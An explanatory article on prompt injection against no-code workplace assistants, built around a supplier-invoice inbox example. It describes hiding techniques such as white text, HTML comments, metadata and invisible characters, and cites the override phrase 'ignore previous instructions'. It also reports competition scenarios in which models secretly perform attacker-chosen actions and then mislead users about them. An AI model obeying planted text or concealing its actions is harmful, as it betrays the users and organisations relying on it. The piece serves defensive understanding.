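# Prompt injection in employee-built assistants and no-code automations

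## What are these assistants, and what is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions the attacker has no authority to give. At first this was mostly a concern for programmers, because connecting a model to a mailbox or a database required code. Employees without programming training can now make the same connections using forms and plain English. The assistants and automations they build read incoming mail, open attachments, visit websites and act through company accounts.

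An *assistant* is a language model set up with instructions, sources to read and often tools. It either answers a person or runs by itself. An *automation* is a workflow that starts on an event, such as a new email, and leaves at least one step to a language model. Vendors tend to call both "agents." The *builder* is the employee who sets up the assistant or automation, usually without writing code. The *user* is the person who relies on its output or actions, and is sometimes also the builder.

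### What an employee can build in late 2026

The simplest product is a chat assistant set up for a particular job. The builder writes a page of instructions, uploads a few documents, such as the company's travel policy, and shares the assistant with colleagues. OpenAI's custom GPTs, introduced in late 2023, made this kind of assistant familiar. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils workspace agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises*, OpenAI will require organizations to convert their custom GPTs to a newer product, on a date it has not set, but individuals will keep theirs for the foreseeable future.

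With workspace agents, the newer product, the builder describes a job or uploads a file, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools and test the result (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). The finished agent runs in the cloud, either on a schedule or when a colleague addresses it in Slack, a workplace chat service. It can draft and send email, edit spreadsheets and update customer records, and the builder can require it to ask permission before sensitive steps. One of OpenAI's own agents researches vendors' sanctions exposure and financial health, and another prepares journal entries and reconciliations for the accounting team's month-end close. Rippling, a software company that tried the product early, says one of its sales consultants built an agent from start to finish without an engineering team. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its launch page, so it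 is poor evidence of how well the product works, but it does show that the product is meant for employees who aren't engineers.

Microsoft's counterpart is Copilot Studio, which the company expanded in several steps over the autumn of 2026. *Build apps, workflows, and agents together* (Moore, 2026) presented a version that puts all three in one place. A week later, *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced agents with their own accounts, memory, and triggers for recurring business processes. The product was still called Copilot Studio in early November, when *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) summarized October's changes.

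Niiranen (2026), an independent consultant, reports in *Perspectives on Ignite 2026*, from Microsoft's annual conference, that the company is removing the small helpers built into individual programs, including its workflow designer, and moving their work to the main Copilot chat. Work IQ, the layer that supplies Copilot with company data, now also draws on business applications such as Dynamics 365, where firms keep customer and finance records. At the same conference, Microsoft and Salesforce launched Copilotforce, a joint product that brings Salesforce's customer data into Microsoft's assistants. These changes are convenient for builders, but they also let a single assistant read and do more than a comparable one could a year earlier.

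Other vendors offer similar tools. Google has assistant and workflow tools for Workspace, its office suite, and Salesforce sells Agentforce for sales and customer service. Zapier and n8n began as workflow automation tools, which link web services from many companies so that an event in one triggers an action in another. Builders can now add a language model as one of the steps.

### How many there are

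Most of the public numbers come from Microsoft, and they count quite different things.

Microsoft's customers built more than a million custom agents in one quarter using Copilot Studio and SharePoint, the company's document-sharing service, according to an earnings call reported by March (2025) in *Microsoft Hits 1MN+ Custom AI Agent Milestone*. That was 130 percent more than in the previous quarter. It is unknown how many of these agents anyone used more than once.

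The best figure on use comes from Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026). More than 80 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents made with Copilot Studio or the simpler Agent Builder. The figure is firmer than a survey because it is based on Microsoft's own usage records for 28 days of November 2025. But the threshold is low. An agent is "active" if its owner has put it into service and it has dealt with a user or run by itself at least once in that period, and a company with one such agent counts the same as a company with ten thousand. Microsoft says in its announcement of the findings that non-technical employees created many of these agents, but gives no share. By April 2026, nearly 90 percent of the Fortune 500 had agents in production, according to *Microsoft Q3 FY26 earnings*, a second-hand account of that month's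 results.

The same Microsoft publication claims that 29 percent of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents for work. According to the footnote, the figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, which Microsoft commissioned in July 2025. These respondents are not representative of office staff, so the figure should not be treated as a measurement of what office staff do.

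Microsoft (2026) told investors on 29 July that companies had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, its service for tracking and controlling agents, two months after launch. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports a count of over 50 million after the following quarter. The July figure covers "tens of thousands" of companies, an average of between 400 and 4,000 agents each. That seems high for agents employees made by hand, and part of the reason may be that the register also accepts other kinds. Agent 365 supports Microsoft's agents, other vendors' agents and agents that run locally on a computer, according to *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (Paoli, 2026). The count can therefore include a programmer's coding tool as well as an invoice sorter, and registration does not show that an agent is running.

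Microsoft itself had more than 100,000 agents in its corporate environment when it was starting to use Agent 365, according to David Johnson, who works on the governance of those agents. A software company is hardly typical, though. None of these figures is specific to assistants built by people without programming training, so at most they show that such assistants are now common in large companies.

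### An example: the supplier inbox

An employee in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills, wants to stop sorting invoices by hand, so she spends an afternoon building an assistant to sort them.

She begins with the *instructions*, the standing text that defines the model's job. In a few paragraphs of ordinary English, she tells it to read each message, find the supplier, the amount and the due date, check them against the supplier list, and write a short summary for the team. Next she chooses the *trigger*, the event that starts a run without anyone asking. She picks the arrival of any email at the company's invoice address. She then adds her department's shared spreadsheet of suppliers as a *knowledge source*, which is reference material the assistant can search when it needs to.

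She does the rest with *connectors*. A connector is a ready-made link between the assistant and another service, with stored permission to use it. She connects the mailbox, the spreadsheet, the team chat and the system that holds supplier records, and signs in to each once. From then on the assistant can use those services whether or not she is at her desk.

A run goes like this:

1. An email with an invoice attached reaches the invoice address, and the platform starts the assistant.
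2. The platform assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. At this point it holds the builder's instructions, the email and the text of the attachment.
3. The model produces a *tool call*, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. This one asks for the supplier's row in the spreadsheet. The software fetches the row and adds it to the context.
4. Further tool calls follow in the same way. One fetches the supplier's website, to check a name or an address, and the text of that page joins the context as well.
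5. With a last tool call the assistant posts its summary to the team chat. If the builder has allowed it, the assistant may also reply to the supplier or change the supplier's record, for instance a new contact person or new bank details.

The model can act on the mailbox and the records only by writing requests, which other software carries out using the builder's stored permission. By the end of the run, the model's context contains text from at least four authors: the builder, whoever sent the email, whoever wrote the attachment, and whoever runs the website. The colleagues who read the summary in the chat did not type a request and may not know that a website was involved.

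### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types to the assistant. For example, a visitor to a company's website might try to persuade the customer-service assistant to reveal its instructions or grant a discount. The attacker needs access to the assistant, and the conversation usually leaves a record of what they typed.

*Indirect* prompt injection needs no such access. The attacker puts the text, called the *planted instruction*, in something the assistant will read, such as an email, a document, a web page or a database record. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the indirect attack as one in which instructions in outside material steer an agent towards goals that the attacker chose and the user does not want. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check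 for urgent mail. A marketing email in the inbox contains a planted instruction, and the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Marking mail as read is a routine part of that assistant's work, and it is harmful here only because the attacker wanted it done and the user did not.

The supplier-inbox assistant is open to indirect prompt injection. An attacker could plant an instruction in the body of an email, in the attached invoice or on the supplier's website. The instruction could also be in the shared spreadsheet if someone has copied a supplier's text into it. Email is the most convenient route because the message that carries the instruction also starts the run. The attacker needs only the invoice address, which the company gives to every supplier.

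*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a test in which something close to this happened. The security company Zenity made a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had shown off. Any email to a designated inbox started the agent. It had written instructions, a knowledge source that listed which employee looked after which account, and tools for looking up customer records in Salesforce and sending mail. Sharbat emailed the inbox as an outsider would. Without any employee taking part, the agent replied to his outside address with the name of its knowledge source and, after a second email, sent him a list of its tools with their descriptions.

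Zenity sells protection for such agents, it attacked a replica it had built itself, and Sharbat does not say how many attempts he needed. The test dates from mid-2025, and Copilot Studio has changed since. It shows that the attack was possible against a design of this kind, and that an attacker can begin knowing only the assistant's email address. How much further the attacker could get depends mainly on what the builder has connected to the assistant.

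### How it differs from jailbreaking and phishing

*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to break its developer's rules, for example to give instructions for making a weapon. The user typically wants the forbidden output for themselves. In prompt injection, the planted instruction need not ask for anything forbidden. "Send this summary to the following address" is a proper request when it comes from the assistant's builder, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous content may still comply when the same request comes from a stranger. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice, since an attacker can use a jailbreaking technique to make an injection work, and people often use the terms loosely.

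*Phishing* deceives a person. For example, a criminal writes to the accounts department in a supplier's name, gives new bank details and hopes a clerk will believe them. Prompt injection works on the model, and it can succeed before anyone opens the message, or even if no one ever does. Staff training against phishing does little here, because staff may never get a chance to become suspicious. One email can attempt both, and prompt injection can also be used to deceive a person. If a planted instruction gets false bank details into the assistant's summary, the clerk receives them from the department's own tool, which she has more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

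### Where the term comes from

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after others showed publicly that a typed message could override the instructions of simple applications built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form field and the badly written site executes it. Perez and Ribeiro studied the direct form in a paper later that year. At the time, the attacker was usually also the only user, and the likely damage was an embarrassing answer or leaked instructions.

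In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot that could read web pages. When a model reads outside material, anyone who can write that material can try to direct the model, and the victim is someone else who did nothing unusual. Dziemian and colleagues credit these two papers with formalizing the distinction between direct and indirect injection, and note that researchers have since confirmed the indirect attack many times in products on the market.

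## Why does a language model obey text it was only asked to read?

A language model receives the builder's instructions and a stranger's email as parts of one text, with no separate input for instructions. It infers what to do from the whole text, so anyone who writes part of it can influence what the model does.

### One run as the model receives it

The employee who built the supplier-inbox assistant can easily tell her instructions from an incoming invoice, because she typed the instructions into a settings page and the invoice arrived by email. Most of that difference disappears in the context. The platform joins her instructions, the email and its attachment, and then each tool result as it arrives, end to end in that order. It converts everything into one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts the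 next token from all the tokens so far, and repeats this until it has written a summary or a tool call.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The word "send" has the same embedding in the builder's instructions as in a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that embeddings don't record whether the text came from a trusted source.

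The model then relates the tokens to one another through *attention*, a calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. For a current token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the basic score is

(qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where q and k are lists of numbers that the model computes from the two tokens and their surroundings, and d is the length of those lists. A higher score means a larger contribution. As Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, explain, the formula has no term for where either token came from. The source can affect the score only indirectly, through other tokens that announce it.

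### What role markers do

Those other tokens are *role markers*. The platform inserts them to show where each part of the sequence begins and whether it is the builder's instructions, a user's request, the model's own earlier output, or the result of a tool call.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the markers to a formatting trick. An early model might continue a question with another question, so people labelled the lines of a prompt "User:" and "Assistant:" to get an answer. Developers later replaced these labels with reserved tokens and trained models to obey text after a user marker and to treat text after a tool marker as information.

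A marker that labels text as tool output affects the model as any other token does, by changing later calculations so that some continuations become more likely and others less likely. An operating system checks a file's permissions and refuses to open it if they don't allow access, whatever the file contains. There is no such check before the model acts on text marked as tool output.

Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text affects the role a model assigns to it more than the markers around it do. They used a probe, a small classifier that estimates this role from the model's internal state. They trained it on identical web text wrapped in different markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. In all four models they examined, the probe still rated the messages 76 to 88 percent "user"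 and never more than 20 percent "tool."

A further test consisted of 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a confidential file, with only the text around the command changing. The-attempts that the probe rated least user-like succeeded 2 percent of the time, and those it rated most user-like succeeded 70 percent of the time. Simply stating on a web page that the next lines came from the user was often enough to raise the rating.

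The probe covers only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. The markers and the training behind them also have some effect. In another experiment in the paper, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. Success rose to between 56 and 70 percent when the researchers added text imitating the style of the model's reasoning.

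Stronger marking helps only in part. Software can stop outsiders from forging the reserved tokens, as *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) demonstrates, but attackers can still mislead a model with imitations of those tokens, according to *SecPO* (2026). *Nameless Tokenization* also tested an instruction builders might well add, telling the model to treat the incoming message as data, and found that it worked on only some models. Training is also a partial fix. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to keep roles apart had partly learned shortcuts, such as giving more authority to text near the start of the sequence.

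### An attack can look like ordinary work

The builder wrote her instructions in everyday English, so the assistant is useful only if the model can recognize an instruction however she phrases it and fill in steps she left out. The model applies the same ability to everything else in the context.

Business mail is full of legitimate requests. For example, a supplier might ask the company to quote a new order number or to send reminders to a different office. An assistant that ignored every such request would do its job poorly.

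The best-known planted instructions tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, but an attacker can also write ones that are consistent with what the builder asked for. If the builder has told the assistant to keep supplier records up to date, the attacker can present a change of bank details as routine record keeping or as a step in processing a particular invoice.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this type on assistants that recommend products and services. The attacker provided one of three options and could write only the text attached to that option. The attacker could not change the facts about the option, gain extra permissions or see anything about the user. In that text, the attacker told the assistant to keep the option in focus, relate it to what the assistant already knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

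GPT-5 served as the assistant, and six models simulated the users. Compared with neutral text, the planted text raised the share of users who authorized the attacker's option by 77 percentage points on average in one test environment, and by 47 and 34 points in the two others. Simulated users may give in more easily than people, so these figures don't predict sales. The assistant was supposed to recommend, personalize and offer help, so a check for forbidden actions would have caught nothing.

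### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database queries by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. The remedy is the *parameterized query*, in which the site sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database fixes the query's structure before the text is filled in, so it treats the text as a value even if it is valid SQL.

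In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar remedy. His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides text telling the model to approve the application. As with SQL injection, the system carries out data as if it were an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce because, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'."

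*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar. SQL has a formal grammar that lets a program determine where the command ends and the value begins, but English has no equivalent. "Payment should go to the account below" may be a fact about an invoice or an order to change a record, and the words alone don't show which.

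David C lists three kinds of countermeasure: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking the data for the model. He thinks all three try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. Organizations should therefore reduce its likelihood and impact, and should consider not using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

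He bases his forecast partly on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection. The forecast is an expert's judgement in a blog post, unsupported by experiments, and he states its central claim as a probability.

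### The confused deputy

David C prefers a comparison with an older security problem, the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate access rights to do something that person isn't allowed to do. For example, a printing service might be able to write to any folder on a company's server. An employee with no access to the payroll folder could ask the service to save its output there under the name of an existing file, and the service would overwrite that file.

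The supplier-inbox assistant can be misused in the same way. A stranger who emails an invoice cannot open the supplier records, but the assistant can, using the permission its builder stored. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, the records system would accept the change because the request is valid and comes from an authorized account.

The printing service's programmer can fix it by making it check the rights of the employee who asked, because the service knows who that was. The assistant's model, however, computes a request from text that several people wrote, and nothing in the request shows whose sentence prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

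### Can developers build the separation into the model?

Pant and colleagues try to turn this pessimism into a proof. They consider how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at a model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so the error disappears only without any overlap. For the initial embeddings the overlap is certain, because instructions and emails share most of their words. For the later stages of processing, where the model settles what to do, the authors assume an overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee. A model that resisted all but one attack in a million would be consistent with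 it.

Other researchers treat the missing separation as a design problem. The platform has information about where each token came from, and could pass it to the model in a form that an attacker cannot forge. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, so that "send" in an email has a different embedding from "send" in the instructions.

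To measure the effect, the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data, and credited models for carrying it out only when it appeared in the instructions. Scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of planted instructions fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on one benchmark and from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on another. When the researchers gave the planted text the embeddings of an instruction, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was causing the improvement. The models were small, and each test was a single exchange. Planted instructions still succeeded 28 percent of the time on the first benchmark, so a model can apparently have a clear signal of where text came from and still obey it.

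Zhang and colleagues instead changed attention by adding a term to the score between two tokens. The term depends on where the tokens came from and is strongly negative when the model's own output draws on untrusted text. They report attack success close to zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with answers about as good as before. However, the labels in their training data were unrealistically precise, because only the planted instruction was marked untrusted and the document around it counted as permitted. An email platform can only mark the whole message as coming from outside, and an assistant that almost ignores the message cannot read the amount due.

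The most convincing results so far come from *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A model runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and some matter more than others for following instructions. The researchers gave each head its own gates, which learn how much to reduce attention to untrusted text. Heads that help the model follow instructions can largely ignore that text while other heads still use it.

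To test the gates, the team trained a second model to rewrite planted instructions until they worked. They compared the gates with SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instructions to planted ones. The table gives the highest success rate any of these trained attackers reached.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
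| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The benchmark's standard attacks, which do not adapt to the model, never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, with or without a defence. A perfect score against such attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still get past the gates in half of the cases, using about three times as much computing power as without them. With the gates, Llama completed 18 percent of one set of agent tasks, down from 34 percent. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse at reporting attacks. When asked to summarize emails and flag any planted instructions, it flagged 3 percent of the instructions, down from 11 percent. ASIDE did much worse in the same study because it left GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to make usable tool calls.

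These methods require changes to the model, which an employee working in Copilot Studio or ChatGPT cannot make. *ResumeShield* (2026) treats access to the model as the distinction that matters most to practitioners comparing defences. Even if a vendor installed such gates, someone would still have to decide which sources to trust, and Shilov and colleagues state that their method does not do this. In the supplier-inbox example, the department's own spreadsheet would probably count as trusted, including any text a colleague had copied into it from a supplier's email.

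## Why can the user not see the planted instructions?

When an assistant processes an invoice, it receives text that a program has extracted from the file, which can include lines that an employee who opens the invoice never sees on the page. Users can also miss planted instructions because assistants read material that nobody at the company has opened, automations run while no one is watching, and the final answer may leave out what the assistant did before giving it.

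### The screen and the model receive different things

A PDF stores a page as a series of drawing commands that each place a shape from a font at a certain position. A PDF viewer carries out these commands to show the reader letters. Many platforms give the model text instead of a picture, so they first run *text extraction*, which recovers the characters from the file and puts them in order.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that displaying a PDF and extracting its text rely on different parts of the file. The font determines the shape on the screen, while a separate lookup table can determine the extracted character. The PDF standard, which was not designed with language models in mind, does not require the two to match. This separation has legitimate uses, since it lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts and helps software for blind readers.

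The simplest way to hide instructions from the user is through styling. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes text in the same colour as the background, text underneath an image, text outside the visible area of the page, and fully transparent text. All of it stays in the file, so software can still extract it. White text on a white page is the most common method, and people have found instructions to language models hidden this way in many academic papers.

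Other hiding places need no styling, because people rarely or never see them in normal use:

- **Comments.** Web pages and many emails are written in HTML, a code that allows notes for programmers. A browser does not display these notes, but they can remain in the raw text a model receives, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out.
- **Metadata.** Files carry information about themselves, such as a document's author or a photograph's location. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for digital investigations, classes image metadata as hidden from someone viewing the document. The model can read it only if the software passes it on as text.
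- **Invisible characters.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, includes some characters with no visible shape. An attacker can encode a whole sentence in them, and the reader sees nothing or a gap.
- **Hidden spreadsheet cells.** When someone hides a row, a column or a whole sheet, its contents stay in the file.
- **Speaker notes.** These belong to the presentation file but do not appear on the slides.
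- **Text in images.** A model that can process images may read lettering that is too small or too faint for a person to notice. If the platform extracts only text, this lettering does not reach the model.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found that about 70 percent of planted instructions on the web were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the software that converts the file, and Liu and Ming measured this for PDFs. They built 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text. They put each into a one-page document with a statement or answer that was not visible on the page, then asked seven commercial AI services to summarize the document or answer a question about it. Each service was affected by between 12 and 21 of the 25 kinds. Most mismatches that worked at all worked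 in at least eight of ten tries. When they removed the mismatch and kept the visible page the same, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted content.

The planted content was false information with no instructions. The experiment therefore shows what reaches the model, but not how often the model would follow an instruction that arrived the same way.

Only 11 of the 25 kinds used hidden text. In others, the page displayed one word and extraction returned another, or extraction read the columns of a table in the wrong order. An invoice could show the correct amount on the screen while the model receives a different one. That would be falsified data rather than prompt injection, because the model would not be following instructions, but a filter for hidden text would miss it.

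The route a document takes to the model can matter as much as the choice of model. With GPT-5.4, 21 of the mismatches worked through OpenAI's own programming interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. With Google's Gemini 3, 12 worked through the programming interface. In Gemini's web chat, none worked in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked in a document of 120 pages. Liu and Ming attribute this to the chat converting shorter documents to images and switching to text extraction for long ones, perhaps to save money. The user gets no sign of the switch, so someone who tested the chat only with a short file would wrongly conclude that long files were safe too.

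These tests cover only PDF files and do not include Copilot Studio or other tools for building workflows. It is less clear how often hidden cells or speaker notes reach the model in those products.

### One invoice at four stages

Suppose an invoice arrives at the supplier inbox with an extra line of white text below the total. In that line, the attacker tells the assistant to replace the supplier's contact address in the records and to leave the change out of its summary. The table shows what happens if the attack works, with "[planted line]" in place of the attacker's words.

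| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| What the employee sees on the page | Hartwell Paper, invoice 4417, $1,840.00, due 30 November. Blank space below the total. |
| What extraction yields | Hartwell Paper, invoice 4417, $1,840.00, due 30 November. [planted line] |
| What the model is given | The builder's instructions. The supplier's email. Hartwell Paper, invoice 4417, $1,840.00, due 30 November. [planted line] The supplier's row from the spreadsheet. |
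| What the summary says | Hartwell Paper, invoice 4417, $1,840.00, due 30 November. Supplier found in the list. |

A careful colleague who compared the invoice with the summary would find the same supplier, amount and date in both, and conclude that the assistant had worked correctly. The planted line appears only in the two middle rows, and platforms do not usually show users the extracted text next to the document.

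Her check would catch a misread amount, the kind of mistake people expect from such a tool. To catch this attack, she would have to look at the supplier's record, and nothing in the summary gives her a reason to.

### The assistant reads sources the user never opens

In the invoice example, the employee could at least open the file, but often the user does not know which files or pages the assistant has read. To answer a question about a supplier, an assistant may search a shared folder, pick five documents, visit the supplier's website and follow a link from there. The user chose none of these sources, and many may be new to her. A planted instruction in any of them can affect the answer.

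Many assistants list sources under their answers, but the list can be incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, reviews earlier audits that distinguish the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited. It warns against treating the citations as a full record of what the assistant retrieved. A page could therefore supply a planted instruction without appearing in the list.

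People also seldom open the sources they are shown. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even with this task, the students rarely looked at the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 12 percent for clicking a reference and about 22 percent for hovering over one to see a preview. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references.

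A study of twelve students answering general-knowledge questions is weak evidence about office work, but a larger dataset from web search points the same way. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked people's ordinary browsing. When Google placed an AI-written summary above the results, users clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits. Many of them may have wanted only a quick fact, and someone about to pay an invoice has more reason to check.

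A list of sources can make the problem worse. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people grew more confident when an AI system showed sources with its answers. If few of them open the sources, most become more confident without having checked anything. Even a user who opened the source might not see the instruction, because text in a comment or in white would not be visible in the browser.

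### Automations run with nobody present

A person chatting with an assistant knows she has asked for something. She may see it searching or sending a message, and she can stop it or ask why. The supplier-inbox assistant starts when an email arrives, which could be late on a Saturday night, and finishes within minutes. Nobody sees any result until someone reads the summary on Monday morning, perhaps along with sixty other summaries from the weekend.

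The assistant may not even produce a summary for the user to read. When Sharbat attacked the replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent, the agent replied to his outside address without any employee taking part. Security researchers call this a *zero-click* attack, meaning that the victim does nothing beyond using the system normally. Unless the builder has required someone to approve a step, no one has to look at the attacker's email, the assistant's reasoning or its reply.

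Responsibility for the assistant can also become unclear. The builder knows what it is supposed to do but may no longer look at its output, especially after changing jobs. The colleagues who use the output may never have seen the builder's instructions or the list of connected services. If a supplier's contact address changes, each person can reasonably assume someone else changed it.

Most products keep a history of tool calls, which could reveal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, but they did not measure this. The claim is plausible for an agent that works for hours, but less so for the supplier inbox, where a run makes a handful of tool calls and an unexpected change to a record would be easy to find. But nobody has a reason to open the history of a run that seems to have gone well.

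### The final answer can hide what was done

Users can't rely on the assistant's reply to reveal an attack, because the same model writes the reply and follows the planted instruction. An attacker can tell the model to take a harmful action and leave it out of the reply.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often attackers achieve both. In March 2026 they published the results of a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with support from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

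In 18 of the 41 scenarios, an assistant used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or health care. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario had a harmless task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action the attacker wanted the assistant to take.

#### The double criterion

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. First, a program tested whether the assistant had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the one the attack was meant to trigger. Then a language model scored the assistant's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, meaning the response gave no hint of the planted instruction or the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the assistant to mislead the user about what it had done.

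In the scenario where a marketing email contains a planted instruction, the attack passes the first check if the assistant marks the message about the contract deadline as read. It passes the second if the user gets a normal-looking summary that omits both the deadline and the planted instruction. She can't tell from the summary that anything is missing, and if she opens her inbox, the deadline message no longer stands out as unread.

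In a shopping scenario, the user asks the assistant to post a five-star review, but an instruction planted among the existing reviews tells it to post a one-star review instead. If the attack succeeds, the assistant posts the one-star review and tells the user that her five-star review is online.

Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the check on the action, so not every recorded success demonstrates concealment.

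#### Results

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scenarios in which the assistant used tools are the closest to what office employees build, and they had the highest average rate, at 4.8 percent. The average was 3.1 percent for operating a computer and 2.5 percent for software work.

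Every model was still vulnerable to people who kept trying, even though the success rate per attempt was low. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts. In 53 percent of those cases, the attack also passed the check on the response, which had to mislead as required and contain no clue to the action. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack passed this check in 24 percent of the cases where the model carried out the action. The other responses contained a clue or failed to mislead as required, but a busy user might miss a clue that the judge found by looking for it.

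Attacks could also carry over from one model to another. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others. One template, with only small changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

#### Limits of the competition

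The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They knew exactly which action to bring about, and they could read the whole conversation up to the attack and see which tools the assistant had already used. Someone who emails a company's invoice address would have to guess most of this or find it out first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition did not include attacks spread over several messages, which might succeed more often.

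Most of the models also ran without *thinking*, a mode in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 used it. In the reruns, 30 percent of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded with thinking on and 35 percent with it off, a modest difference found in a single model. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some products add around the model.

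The models date from 2025, and newer ones can be harder to attack. The attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the reruns, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sponsors included companies whose models were being tested, and Anthropic, which makes the best-performing model, proposed the competition. The organizers hid the models' names from participants, which reduces the concern about bias.

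The competition's main limitation as evidence about visibility is that a language model judged the concealment. The results show that an assistant can do harm and then write a reply that another model rates as unsuspicious, but the competition did not test whether a person would have noticed.

### An instruction can also pass in plain sight

A planted instruction can look like ordinary business mail, so an attacker does not always need to hide it. An employee who reads a request to record new contact details takes it as a routine task that someone will handle later, and does not consider that the assistant may already have acted on it.

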